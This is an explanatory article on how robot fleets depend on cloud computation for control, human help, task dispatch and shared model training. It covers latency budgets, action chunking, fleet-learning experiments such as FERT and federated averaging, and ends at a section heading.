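# Robot fleets that depend on central cloud intelligence, and how that dependence fails

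## What it means for a robot fleet to depend on the cloud

Cloud robotics means running part of a robot's software on computers that the robot reaches over a network, usually servers in a data centre. A robot fleet is a group of robots under one operator, such as a company's robotaxis or a retailer's shelf-carrying machines. The robots in a fleet often share one trained model, one service that assigns their work and one team of human helpers. Sharing makes each robot cheaper and lets all of them benefit from what any one of them records. It also exposes the whole fleet to faults in whatever the robots share. In Wuhan, for instance, many robotaxis stopped in traffic at the same time.

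### From camera to motor

*Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on a model for controlling robots, describes a two-armed robot packing a lunch. The robot pushes a slice of bread into a narrow plastic bag, zips it shut, puts it in a lunch bag with an energy bar and a container of grapes, and zips the lunch bag closed. It succeeded in all 20 attempts, each lasting more than two minutes. The model is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Its larger part, the backbone, runs in a data centre, and a smaller decoder runs on the robot's own computer.

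In each cycle, cameras photograph the table while sensors in the joints measure the position of the arms. A program on the robot sends the images and the instruction to the data centre. The backbone there computes an intermediate result and returns it in under 160 milliseconds. The decoder turns that result into an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. The whole cycle, from image to chunk, takes about 250 milliseconds.

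The motors receive a new command every 20 milliseconds, so 12 or 13 commands fall due while a single chunk of movements is on its way. The robot therefore has to use movements it has already received. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) describes a system that stores the last chunk in a buffer on the robot. When a new chunk arrives, the software estimates how old it is, skips the movements whose time has passed and blends the rest into the current motion. A separate process sends commands from the buffer to the motors at a fixed rate, regardless of network conditions, until the buffer is empty.

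Cameras and motors have to be on the robot. The heavy computation between them can run on board, in a data centre, or on an edge server, which is a computer between the robots and the cloud that is located near the robots, for example in the same building. The term "edge" is sometimes used more broadly. AWS's *Why would I connect my robots to the cloud?* (2024), a guide from Amazon's cloud business, applies it to any hardware outside the data centre, including the robots.

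A remote server can return a robot's next action sooner than a computer on the robot can. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) timed four vision-language-action models (VLAs) on a Jetson AGX Thor, a small computer that Nvidia builds for robots, and on server-class graphics processors (GPUs) that the robot reached over WiFi. The servers returned results up to about three times faster, even counting the time spent on the wireless connection. This is a comparison of latency, which *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) defines as the time from the robot's observation to the arrival of the action computed from it.

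A distant data centre leaves less time to spare. The survey *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) describes two-armed robots that send images to a cloud GPU ten times a second. The model takes 70 to 80 of the 100 milliseconds in each cycle, which leaves 20 to 30 for the network and all image handling. One way round this is to divide the work by urgency. The design in *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) keeps a slow planning model in the cloud and handles vision and movement near the robot. The nearby part uses the latest plan it has and never waits for a new one.

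Availability is the share of time in which a service responds at all. A service with 99.9% availability is down for almost nine hours a year. For a moving robot, high latency can have the same effect as an outage, because a response that misses its deadline may be no more useful than none. Adamopoulos and colleagues set a target of 98% of responses on time. At that rate, a robot that sends two requests a second would get a late response every 25 seconds on average. Whether the delay is noticeable depends on how much movement the robot has left in its buffer.

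How much delay a robot can tolerate depends on the layer of control. Humanoids from the American company Figure run balance at 1,000 cycles a second, the policy that moves the limbs at 200, and the planner above it at 7 to 9, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 Architecture* (2026), a commentary on Google's newer robot models. Task planning, which decides what to do next, is slower still. Google sells a separate model for it, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Hansen and Xu (2026) call "a high-level brain for robots" in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. The model takes in video, tracks a task's progress and passes each step to a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Developers reach it over the internet, and its only output is text, according to Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* (2026), so it never drives a motor directly. The streaming version accepts at most one image a second.

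Learning is the slowest layer. Google collected between 2,000 and 5,000 demonstrations for each specialised task, including the lunch task. If each lunch demonstration took two minutes, about as long as the robot itself took, recording them all would take 67 to 167 hours before any training could start.

| Layer | Typical time scale | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Motor control and balance | 1 to 20 milliseconds | On the robot |
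| Movement planning | 0.1 to 0.5 seconds | On the robot, an edge server or a data centre |
| Task planning | Seconds | Usually a data centre |
| Learning | Days, for small adaptations hours | Usually a data centre |

### Four kinds of dependence

A fleet can depend on the cloud for its actions, human help, orders and training. An interruption to each one shows up after a different delay.

The lunch-packing robot depends on a remote model for each action. In this arrangement, which engineers call cloud inference, the model runs on servers in a data centre and sends its results back over a network. AWS describes an extreme form in which the robot itself runs only a small program that reads sensors and moves motors. Losing the connection then affects the robot almost immediately. π0, a widely used vision-language-action model (VLA) from the company Physical Intelligence, outputs movements in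 chunks of 50 in its original configuration, which is one second of motion at 50 commands a second.

A fleet's dependence on remote people is intermittent. When a robotaxi meets a situation its software cannot resolve, it sends a request to remote assistance staff, who answer or suggest a path but do not drive the car continuously. Each car needs help only occasionally, so a small team can cover a large fleet as long as the cars get stuck at different times. When a blackout in San Francisco darkened the traffic lights, cars got stuck at the same time. Remote staff can also contribute to the learning layer, and IEEE's *Cloud robotics* notes that their labels for ambiguous images are fed back into the shared model.

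A fleet also depends on its management service, the central software that assigns tasks, sends commands and updates, and collects data. A warehouse robot may lift a shelf and steer across the floor without help, but the customer orders it fills are stored in a central system. Similarly, a car that is able to drive itself stays parked if the service does not give it permission to leave. A robot that loses this connection can often finish its current task, but then it sits idle even though it still works.

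When a fleet loses its cloud connection, its dependence on central training and updates takes the longest to show. A robot that receives no new software for a week works much as it did the week before. A defective update is more dangerous than a missed one, because an over-the-air update (new software sent over a network) can carry the same defect to every robot.

On-board control means computing a robot's actions on hardware inside the robot, which removes only the need for a remote model at each action. A robotaxi steers and brakes with computers in the car, but it still gets its trips from a dispatch service, calls on remote staff in odd situations and drives with software that its maker trained centrally. Google's smallest robot model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, is similar. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, presents it as a VLA for places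 without an internet connection. A robot's owner can adapt the model to a new two-armed body in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, but the original model comes from Google. A company that says its robots drive themselves or work offline has told us where their actions are computed, but not who helps them, gives them orders or changes their software.

### From "cloud robotics" to shared models

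Engineers were separating robots' bodies from their brains before the cloud existed. In the 1990s, a laboratory at the University of Tokyo built small humanoids whose high-level software ran apart from their motors and sensors. James Kuffner, a roboticist then at Google, cited them as forerunners of cloud-connected robots in a workshop talk, *Cloud-Enabled Humanoid Robots* (Kuffner, 2010). He compared cloud-connected robots to netbooks, cheap laptops that leave heavy computing and storage to servers. A robot would upload a picture of an object and download its name, mass, friction and instructions for grasping it. Kuffner listed latency and bandwidth as known problems of remote control, but he expected networks to improve because mobile broadband had become about 2,400 times faster in ten years.

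Rapyuta Robotics' *Cloud Robotics* (2020) and the Aspen Institute's *Robots with the Heads in the Clouds* both credit Kuffner with coining "cloud robotics" in 2010. Kuffner's slides from that year use "cloud-enabled" instead. "Cloud robotics" appears a year later in *Cloud-Enabled Humanoids* (Kuffner, 2011), which also lists RoboEarth among related efforts. RoboEarth was a European project to let robots benefit from one another's experience. Its researchers built an open-source cloud platform named Rapyuta and an online database that robots could query about their surroundings.

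In a later survey, which IEEE summarises, Kehoe, Patil, Abbeel and Goldberg sorted the field into four capabilities: large datasets, computing power on demand, collective learning, and human help with tasks that robots handle poorly. These already covered three of the four dependences but not fleet management, perhaps because few researchers had robot fleets at the time.

Shared models have since taken over much of the database's role. RoboEarth's robots looked up entries, whereas a VLA stores what it has learned in its numerical parameters, and every robot that runs a copy gets all of it. *Gemini Robotics 2 Architecture* describes how Google ran a single set of parameters on Apollo 2 humanoids with two different types of hand and on a pair of Franka arms. Mistakes are harder to correct in a shared model than in a database, because an engineer can change a wrong database entry but can't find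 a model's mistake in any single place in its parameters.

### The economic case for centralising

Advocates usually begin with the price of the robot. Kuffner's slides list cheaper and lighter hardware with longer battery life among the benefits. Adamopoulos and colleagues cite earlier work in which running the model on board shortened a robot's operating time by up to 45%, and they add that the weight of a powerful GPU can make the robot unstable. A typical VLA needs about 10 gigabytes of memory and a server GPU has 80 or more, so several models fit on one GPU. In their largest experiment, four GPUs running eight different models could serve 64 robots, or 16 per GPU. These savings come from a server on the premises, so they support sharing a computer but are only a weak reason to put it in another city.

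A better argument for the distant data centre is that it can run larger models. In Google's 2025 trials, the model with its backbone in the cloud beat a version of π0 that ran on a workstation beside the robot. Google had trained both on the same data, and the report attributes the lead to the more powerful backbone. The result calls for some caution because Google was testing its own product against a rival that it had rebuilt itself. In 2026 Google also released On-Device 2 for customers who cannot rely on a connection, so it does not treat the data centre as the right place for every robot's model.

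The Robot Report's *Cloud robotics will lead to general purpose robots, says Toyota's Kuffner* quotes Kuffner on his four children, who all spilled their drinks many times. He wished he could have passed the lesson from one brain to the next. Robots that share a model can do roughly that by pooling their experience. This needs only an occasional connection, long enough to upload recordings and download the model's next version, and a robot can do both while it charges.

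AWS gives a simpler, administrative reason to use the cloud. Someone can update ten robots by hand and read their logs one by one, but not ten thousand. In its guide, AWS recommends the cloud, a service it sells, to anyone who plans to grow past about ten robots. But it also says that only robots with a guaranteed internet connection should rely on the cloud for critical systems, a condition that few robots moving through a city could meet.

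### How large the fleets are

Amazon has the largest fleet considered here, with over 1 million robots deployed according to *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (Wilkins, October 2026). Most of these robots only carry things. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), relays an interview in which Scott Dresser, a vice-president of Amazon's robotics business, said that only a few thousand are arms that can grasp goods or parcels. For most of the fleet, the most important dependence is probably on the central software that decides which shelf goes where. The arms also depend on human workers in the same building. In early 2025, about 19% of the requests to Vulcan, an arm that picks items from shelves, went to these workers because the software found no workable plan, and some shelves had to make an extra trip.

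Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 4,000 vehicles on 19 October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a reported target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 and notes that such growth requires remote operators as well as cars.

The size of humanoid fleets is harder to estimate. Google's July 2026 announcement focuses on abilities. Parada describes an Apollo 2 robot, built by Apptronik, carrying a watering can from a table to a bin on a low shelf, but does not say how many robots are at work. Google offers the VLA behind that demonstration only to early-access partners, which suggests trials more than a fleet in regular service.

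## How a fleet's experience becomes one shared model

Fleet learning means improving one shared model with experience from many robots. In each cycle, a robot records an attempt at a task, a person or a sensor labels it a success or failure, and the robot uploads the recording. A central server retrains the model on the pooled recordings, engineers test the result, and the new version goes back to every robot.

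In 2026 a team led by Chao Yu of Tsinghua University ran this loop on 96 two-armed robots that packed phones into boxes for a working day, and reported the results in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. The robots came from AgiBot, a Chinese manufacturer whose engineers took part in the study.

### One attempt on its way round the loop

The robot takes two to three minutes to pack a phone. It puts a manual, a charging cable, a charger, a phone case and the phone into a box and closes the lid, while saving images from three cameras, the positions of its joints and every movement it makes. A typical recording has about 3,500 time steps and takes up 1.58 gigabytes. The recording stays at the robots' site until the attempt is over, so if there is a crash halfway through, the fleet loses one partial recording and nothing needs to be cleaned up in the data centre.

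An operator then marks the attempt as a success or a failure and resets the table. Marking takes little effort but provides little information. A robot that drops the charger gets the same mark as one that knocks over the lid, and the mark doesn't show when the attempt went wrong. Some tasks can be labelled automatically. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016) describes experiments in which a grasp by one of Google's robot arms was labelled successful if the gripper had stayed more than one centimetre open, since something had to be between its fingers. It is harder to detect with a sensor whether a box is well packed.

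In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) timed the upload on 16 AgiBot robots. Half of the recordings were ready for training within 41 seconds of the end of the attempt, and 99% within 148 seconds. The server draws small batches from the pool of recordings and adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each batch. Meanwhile, the robots keep working with older versions of the model, so part of the pool always shows mistakes that the newest version may no longer make.

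A new version took a median of 38 seconds to reach a robot. *SOP* (2026), which describes an earlier AgiBot system, reports that such an update is 780 megabytes, because the server sends only the retrained parts of the model. Robots install the update between attempts so that no recording mixes the behaviour of two versions.

These laboratories left testing until the end. Wang and colleagues' server sent out a new version every 50 training steps, and their published algorithm includes no test between versions. Yu's team tested its finished models on two robots that had taken no part in training, with 60 attempts on each. For phone packing, those attempts take two to three hours per robot, not counting resets. A laboratory can postpone testing because people are watching the robots, but a company whose robots are with customers has to test each version before sending it out, because an error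 in the shared model reaches every robot.

### What it costs to pool recordings

The 96 robots finished 24 attempts a minute. At 1.58 gigabytes each, their recordings would use about 5 of the 30 gigabits per second available on the site's dedicated link to the data centre, and the day's 9,834 attempts would total more than 15 terabytes. Few other places have such a link. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would need over ten minutes to send each recording of a three-minute task.

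Robots outside the laboratory therefore cannot share most of what they see. *Sampling Training Data for Continual Learning Between Robots and the Cloud* (2020) lists four burdens of pooling data: network transfer, storage, human labelling and computing time for training. To reduce these, it proposes HarvestNet, a small program on the robot that sends only examples relevant to the task.

When each robot chooses its uploads independently, many may send images of the same scene. In *Data Games* (2023), each robot may upload a fixed number of images at the end of a round, such as a day. The method picks images that give the combined pool the right mix, such as equal numbers from each class. In *OpenBot-Fleet* (2024), which uses smartphones as the computers for its mobile robots, the user can watch each recording before deciding whether to upload or discard it.

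Any of these filters can distort what the fleet learns. Software can pick only what it recognises as interesting, so the failures a robot doesn't detect are probably the most likely to go unshared. If users discarded every recording of a messy kitchen, the fleet's model would be trained mostly on tidy ones.

### From one skill to general models

Google's grasping experiment already had most of the loop in 2016. Over two months, between 6 and 14 robot arms made about 800,000 attempts to pick household and office objects out of bins. They began with random movements, which succeeded 10% to 30% of the time depending on the objects and produced roughly half the data. The rest came from grasps that used the latest version of the network, which the researchers updated only four times. People only had to switch the system on and replace the objects, but the arms learned just one skill.

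Robots need human help with harder tasks, so the number of available people limits the fleet. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied which robots a few remote supervisors should help when every correction also trains the shared model. Its software gives each robot a priority score and assigns free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. Stuck robots normally come first, then those whose next action is uncertain, then those at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, stuck robots wait, because an hour spent demonstrating good movements improves a weak model more than an hour spent freeing robots. With 100 simulated robots, the method achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as the alternatives. The physical test used only four robot arms and two people.

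The 2026 systems apply the loop to vision-language-action models (VLAs), so one model can learn several tasks. In *SOP*, ten robots restocked shelves, folded laundry and assembled boxes for three hours, and people took over whenever a robot was about to fail. The shared model then succeeded in 94% to 98% of attempts, depending on the task. In a smaller comparison, adding 80 hours of human demonstrations to a partly trained model raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%. Three hours of fleet learning raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Demonstrations show how an expert does the task, but they rarely include the awkward positions a robot gets into.

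Wang and colleagues also used failed attempts, which show which situations lead to failure. Their method, a form of reinforcement learning, trains a second network to estimate how likely the robot is to succeed from each situation, then shifts the model towards movements that raise the estimate. Across eight tasks, including restocking a freezer and brewing tea, a model trained only on demonstrations had an average score of 0.76. Learning from stored recordings raised the average to 0.88, and four hours of live learning on 16 robots raised it to 0.95. The scores for the four long tasks include partial credit for each step, so 0.95 is not the share of tasks completed.

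### Learning from 96 robots without new demonstrations

In both AgiBot systems, experts were on standby to take control. Yu's team wanted to know whether a fleet could keep improving after the experts left. They started from π0, Physical Intelligence's model that outputs movements in chunks, and trained a separate version for each of five tasks. People first demonstrated the task, then watched robots attempt it and corrected them. These corrections raised the average success rate from 36.3% to 81.0%. The fleet learned from its own attempts only after this stage, so most of the improvement still came from human experts.

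The team's learning algorithm, failure-guided experience retrieval fine-tuning (FERT), trains the model to imitate only successful attempts and uses failures to choose which parts of those attempts to emphasise. If a robot fails to get the lid onto the box, for example, FERT takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end and converts each moment into numbers that describe the camera images and joint positions. It then searches the pool of successful recordings for the ten stretches that match best. A matching stretch may last up to twice as long, because another robot may have made the same movement more slowly. FERT adds one second before and after each stretch and trains the model on these longer stretches more often.

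The mathematics of "more often" is simple. Every chunk of successful movements has a weight, and the chance that training picks a chunk is proportional to its weight. After each search the weight becomes

$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.88\,w_{\text{old}} + s,$$

where $s$ is the share of the chunk that lies inside a retrieved stretch. A new chunk starts at 0.5. If a search retrieves all of it, its weight rises to 1.44, while a chunk that the search passes over drops to 0.44. Training will now pick the retrieved chunk about three times as often. If robots stop failing at the lid, the extra weight fades over later searches.

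The team proved that this kind of weighting beats uniform practice for a small enough training step, but the proof assumes that the search favours the stages where robots fail most. An experiment with 16 robots gives more direct support. The phone-packing model started with a success rate of 79.2%, which rose to 86.7% with the search. Without the search, the model imitated all its successes equally and its rate fell to 64.2%.

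| Task | Robots in training | Before FERT | After FERT | RLT | RECAP | People by remote control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 75.8% | 82.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 80.8% | 85.0% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 85.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

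RLT and RECAP are rival learning methods that started from the same models and kept using human corrections. RLT trains a small add-on that adjusts the model's movements on a single robot. RECAP estimates which recorded movements did better than expected and trains the model to prefer them. FERT beat both on every task, but the comparison was uneven. For phone packing, RLT learned from about 40 complete attempts on one robot, while the 96-robot fleet made 9,834. The team also gave RECAP one round of improvement, although RECAP's inventors use several. The human results also need careful interpretation, because they measure people steering a robot remotely. One of the six operators packed the phone correctly in 5 of 20 attempts, while two others each succeeded in 19.

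FERT needs no experts during this stage, but someone had to judge each of the 9,834 attempts and put the phone, box and accessories back in place. That work grows with the fleet, and a robot in a real packing plant would need another way to detect whether it had succeeded.

### Keeping 96 robots in the loop

The infrastructure, FATS (fault-tolerant asynchronous training system), connects the robots to six cloud servers with 48 graphics processors. The servers retrain the model and also compute the robots' movements, so this fleet depends on the data centre for control as well as learning. Control and training data share one link but use separate channels. For control, a robot sends a 0.45-megabyte set of images and waits for the answer. A recording for training is more than 3,000 times as large, but no one has to wait for it.

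Robots also do not wait for each other. The team replayed the day's records as if each model update had required one finished attempt from every robot. The fleet would have collected only 33% as many attempts, because each round would have lasted as long as the slowest robot's attempt.

A fault occurred about every 22 minutes. FATS restarts the affected robot's program and leaves the others running. It also labels each message with the identity of the program that sent it. Without that label, a robot could restart and then carry out a movement that the server had computed for its position before the crash. The 30 faults affected 22 robots and took up 1.3% of the fleet's working time. Four of those robots stopped within two minutes of each other because of a shared memory problem and did not return that day. The 1.3% covers only local faults. Yu's team did not model a failure of the cloud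 servers or the link, either of which would have stopped all 96 robots.

### How much a larger fleet helps

For phone packing, the team repeated the training with six fleet sizes.

| Robots | Success rate after FERT |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

The model had started at 79.2%, so training with four or eight robots made it worse. The smallest fleet finished below the starting model on all five tasks, although for flowers and T-shirts the gap was only two or three attempts out of 120. The team suspects that a small fleet has too few successes to match the variety of its failures. Going from 32 to 96 robots reduced the failures from 9 to 2 in 120 attempts. That reduction matters to a factory, but these are few failures from which to judge a trend.

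Every robot trained for the same length of time, so a larger fleet produced more data. It also had proportionally more training processors, each with its own store of recent successes. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of having many different robots from that of more practice. Four robots that trained for 24 times as long might have done nearly as well, or they might have learned behavior specific to their four tables.

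*SOP* offers a partial comparison. A single robot did improve, reaching 80% on shelf restocking after 174 minutes, and four robots reached the same level in 72 minutes. The paper describes the speed-up as near-linear, though four robots were only 2.4 times as fast as one. Human corrections and old demonstrations, both absent from FERT's pool, probably kept the single robot from declining as small fleets did under FERT.

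### Sending model changes instead of recordings

Recordings from a home can show its rooms, belongings and residents. *FedVLA* (2025) gives this as a reason for federated learning, in which robots keep their recordings and send only changes to the model. The server first sends every robot the current model. Each robot, or a computer near it, trains its copy on local recordings and returns the changed parameters. The server combines them, usually by taking a weighted average:

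$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ stands for the parameters from robot $k$, $n_k$ for the number of examples it trained on, and $n$ for the total across all robots. For example, suppose a single parameter starts at 0.50. A robot with 100 examples changes it to 0.58, and a robot with 300 examples changes it to 0.46. The new shared value is 0.25 × 0.58 + 0.75 × 0.46 = 0.49. A real model has millions or billions of parameters, each averaged this way.

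The example also shows a weakness of averaging. The robots' updates pushed the parameter in opposite directions, so the average hardly changed. This happens when robots do different work in different places, and it gets worse the longer each one trains alone. *Federated Subspace Guided Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation for Non-IID Multi-Robot Manipulation* (2026) proposes penalizing each robot's copy during local training if it strays too far from a frozen copy of the server's model, both in how it represents visual input and in the movements it outputs.

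Averaging can still work well. *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested it with three VLAs on 40 simulated tasks and six real ones, with real demonstrations from two or three sites. Federated training could match central training on the same varied data, and it held up at least as well when test conditions changed. Letting each site keep part of the model private helped where the original model was weak, but it left no complete shared model that a new robot could download.

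Federated learning removes the need to hand recordings to a central operator and can save bandwidth. A robot's changes would take up the same space however many recordings it had trained on. If they were 780 megabytes, like an update in SOP, they would be half the size of one phone-packing recording. But the fleet still depends on a central server to combine the changes and distribute the result, and on whoever supplied the original model. Each site also needs computing power for training, and SOP used eight data-centre processors to train on the work of ten robots. When the shared model gets worse, engineers cannot check the recordings to find out why, which also makes poisoned training data harder to spot.

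### Why learning can wait and control cannot

If the link to the data centre had failed while the 96 robots were packing phones, each robot would have run out of instructions after about one second, because it receives 30 movements at a time and carries out 30 a second. It could have gone much longer without uploading its recordings. A robot that makes 15 attempts an hour produces about 24 gigabytes of recordings in that hour, so eight hours' worth would fit on an ordinary 256-gigabyte drive.

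The robots in *SOP* and in the experiments of Wang and colleagues keep a copy of the model on board, so they could keep moving during an outage but would not receive new versions. SOP's upload system queues notices of finished recordings and retries failed deliveries, so the robots and server can be out of sync for a while without losing data. Uploads in *Data Games* are less frequent, at once a day, and Google's arms learned to grasp with four updates in two months.

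Updating robots too often can make the final model worse. When Yu's team sent new versions to 16 phone-packing robots every 500 training steps, the final model succeeded in 86.7% of attempts. With updates every 1,500 steps it succeeded in 80.0%, and with updates every 100 steps, 75.0%. The team attributes the drop at 100 steps to too little experience with any one version.

A robot that spends a week offline keeps making mistakes that the rest of the fleet no longer makes, and when it reconnects, its recordings show the behavior of an outdated model. If a shop changes its packaging during that week, the robot has to handle the new boxes with a model that wasn't trained on them.

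## Controlling a robot with a model in a distant data centre

A robot arm that relies on cloud inference keeps moving only if each new chunk of movements arrives before it finishes the last one. The 96 phone-packing robots had about a second of movement in reserve and a dedicated link to their servers. A robot on a shared Wi-Fi or mobile network may have the same reserve, but the server's responses take longer to reach it and their timing varies more.

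### Where the time goes

The delay starts when light reaches the robot's camera. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PhyAI*, software for running robot models, split it into five parts:

$$T = t_{\text{capture}} + t_{\text{network}} + t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{model}} + t_{\text{handover}}$$

Capture includes preparing the images for the model. The network part is the upload and download, the wait is for a free processor, and the model part is the computation. The handover ends when the robot's controller accepts the chunk, so these times don't include how long the arm takes to respond.

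Engineers at Magiclab Robotics measured several delays that a faster network would not remove. For *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, they filmed a screen showing a running clock, together with a marker on a slowly swinging arm. Comparing the clock reading in each image with the time the image reached the computer gave a camera delay of about 50 milliseconds. The marker trailed the commands by about 15 milliseconds. The model, π0.5, a successor to π0, needed 62 milliseconds on a desktop graphics processor (GPU). The camera and the arm therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the 127-millisecond total. The team later cut the model's time to 22 milliseconds by having it refine its movements in two steps instead of ten, but that shortens the total by less than a third.

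Other teams have measured the remaining stages, on different equipment:

| Stage | Measured delay | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | 50 milliseconds | Magiclab's main camera |
| Encoding (resizing images) | 1 or 11 milliseconds | Physical Intelligence; desktop or small portable computer |
| Upload and download | 7 or 21 milliseconds | Physical Intelligence; wired network, fixed or mobile robot |
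| Queueing and sharing a GPU | Median response rises from 20 to 235 milliseconds | X Square Robot; 8 or 32 emulated robots on one GPU |
| Model computation | 62 or 97 milliseconds | Magiclab or Physical Intelligence; π0.5 on a desktop GPU |
| Execution | 15 milliseconds | Magiclab's arm |

Uploading is usually harder than downloading. The phone-packing robots sent 0.45 megabytes of images per request, while a chunk of 50 movements for two arms, with 14 numbers per movement, takes up about 3 kilobytes.

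None of these network figures involves a distant data centre. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives calculated delays for π0 of 23 milliseconds over a fast wired cloud connection and 273 milliseconds over a slow 4G one. These delays are probably too low, because the calculation allows only 3 milliseconds for the model to run on a data-centre GPU. In *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving*, Bansal, He and colleagues (2026) measured 42 milliseconds for π0.5 on an H100, another data-centre GPU. On a cheaper L40S, the model took 73 milliseconds for one robot and 211 milliseconds for a batch of five.

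### What a delay costs

The Chinese company X Square Robot has deployed hundreds of robots that use vision-language-action models (VLAs). In *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) delayed the responses to one of the company's parcel-handling robots. The robot normally received a response in about 50 milliseconds and processed 1,920 parcels an hour. An extra 50 milliseconds did not reduce its output, but an extra 100 reduced it by about 6% and an extra 200 by 30%.

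In separate trials, the robot also needed more attempts to turn a parcel over when delay was added. It averaged 1.05 attempts with no added delay and 1.75 with an extra 350 milliseconds, though the average fell to 1.30 at 400 milliseconds. Each average came from only 20 parcels, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

Robots tolerate less delay when they handle moving objects. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated arms on targets that moved at 10 centimetres a second. A delay of 100 milliseconds, in which the target moves one centimetre, cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% in another. The paper attributes the losses to old images, which spoil tasks that need precision, such as setting a bowl on a moving plate, and to pauses, which spoil tasks that need continuous motion, such as pulling open a drawer in a moving cabinet.

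### When the next request must leave

A chunk of 50 movements lasts one second if the robot performs 50 a second. If a response takes 300 milliseconds to arrive, the robot carries out 0.3 × 50 = 15 movements while it waits, so it must send the next request while at least 15 movements remain. When the new chunk arrives, the robot skips the first 15 movements, whose time has passed, and has 35 left, enough for 0.7 seconds.

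If the robot sends each request at the last possible moment, any extra delay stops the arm. A response that takes 400 milliseconds instead of 300 leaves it still for 100. If the robot sends each request with 25 movements left, it can absorb an extra 200 milliseconds, but it then sends two requests a second instead of 1.4. If the connection fails just after a chunk has arrived, the arm moves for another 0.7 seconds and then halts. X Square's controller, for example, pauses the robot until a usable chunk arrives.

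There is also a choice about how often to ask. The robot can stop and wait for each response, request a new chunk at the last moment while it keeps moving, or send a new request as soon as the previous response arrives. Wen and colleagues compare these options by the average age of the image behind each movement. If the delay lasts $L$ movements and the robot uses $H$ movements from each chunk, the average age, counted in movements, is

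$$L + \frac{H-1}{2}$$

With the 300-millisecond delay, and 35 movements used per chunk in the first two cases, the options compare as follows:

| When the robot asks | Requests per second | Time standing still | Average age of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops and waits | 1.0 | 30% | 0.64 seconds |
| At the last moment, while moving | 1.4 | None | 0.64 seconds |
| As soon as the last response arrives | 3.3 | None | 0.44 seconds |

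More frequent requests to the server give the arm fresher information, which keeping it in motion does not do by itself. But they also add to the server's load. If many robots share one GPU, the queue and the delay grow, which can cancel the benefit.

Making the model faster also has less effect once the arm no longer waits for it. *PhyAI* describes an ideal case in which computation and movement fully overlap, so the slower of the two determines the robot's speed. Making the model faster still gives the operator slack to absorb slow responses or serve more robots from the same GPU.

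### Average delays and rare long ones

If 99 responses take 100 milliseconds each and one takes a second, the average is only 109 milliseconds, but a robot that had 15 movements left when it sent the slow request will stand still for 0.7 seconds. At 1.4 requests a second, a one-in-a-hundred delay occurs about every 70 seconds. Engineers therefore report the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of responses arrive, as well as the average.

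A change that lowers the median delay can raise the 99th percentile. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 32 emulated robots shared a GPU. At first, the server processed requests in common rounds, each of which had to finish before the next began. Letting each request proceed independently cut the median delay from 352 to 312 milliseconds and raised the number of responses per second by 10%. But the 99th percentile rose from 467 to 560 milliseconds, because requests now interfered with each other on the GPU.

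The number of robots a GPU appears able to serve also depends on the measure used. With the company's full scheduling system, one GPU could handle 18 robots if the median delay had to stay below 150 milliseconds. The number fell to 14 in a second test, where 95% of responses had to meet individual deadlines based on recordings of real parcel handling. The second test changed both the deadlines and the share of responses that had to meet them, so rare delays do not account for the whole gap.

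Bansal and colleagues found less reason to worry about occasional slow responses. They simulated robots with a median network delay of 50 milliseconds in each direction, then made the delays increasingly variable without changing the median. The share of time in which robots had no movements left to carry out hardly changed. It rose steadily when they raised the median from 25 to 500 milliseconds.

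A robot can keep moving through one late response by using the movements already in its queue, which explains much of this result. But the simulation drew each delay independently, so a very slow response was usually followed by an ordinary one. A congested mobile network or a lost Wi-Fi signal can delay many responses in a row, and then the queue runs out. The shared GPU may also have hidden some of the effect. In the busiest simulations, with ten robots that could use only short chunks, the GPU left the robots without movements more than a third of the time, even over a fast network.

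Operators have more control over queueing than over the mobile network. Bansal and colleagues connected ten real arms to one GPU. Nine sorted stationary toy bricks, and the tenth picked bricks off a turning table. Giving the tenth arm priority, instead of serving the most urgent request first, cut its idle time from 43% to 13% and raised its output from 3.7 to 8.3 bricks a minute. The other nine did not slow down, probably because they could use longer chunks of movements. Each result rests on three one-minute runs. Operators can also add replicated servers, which shorten the queue and provide a fallback if one fails.

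### How real-time chunking joins two chunks

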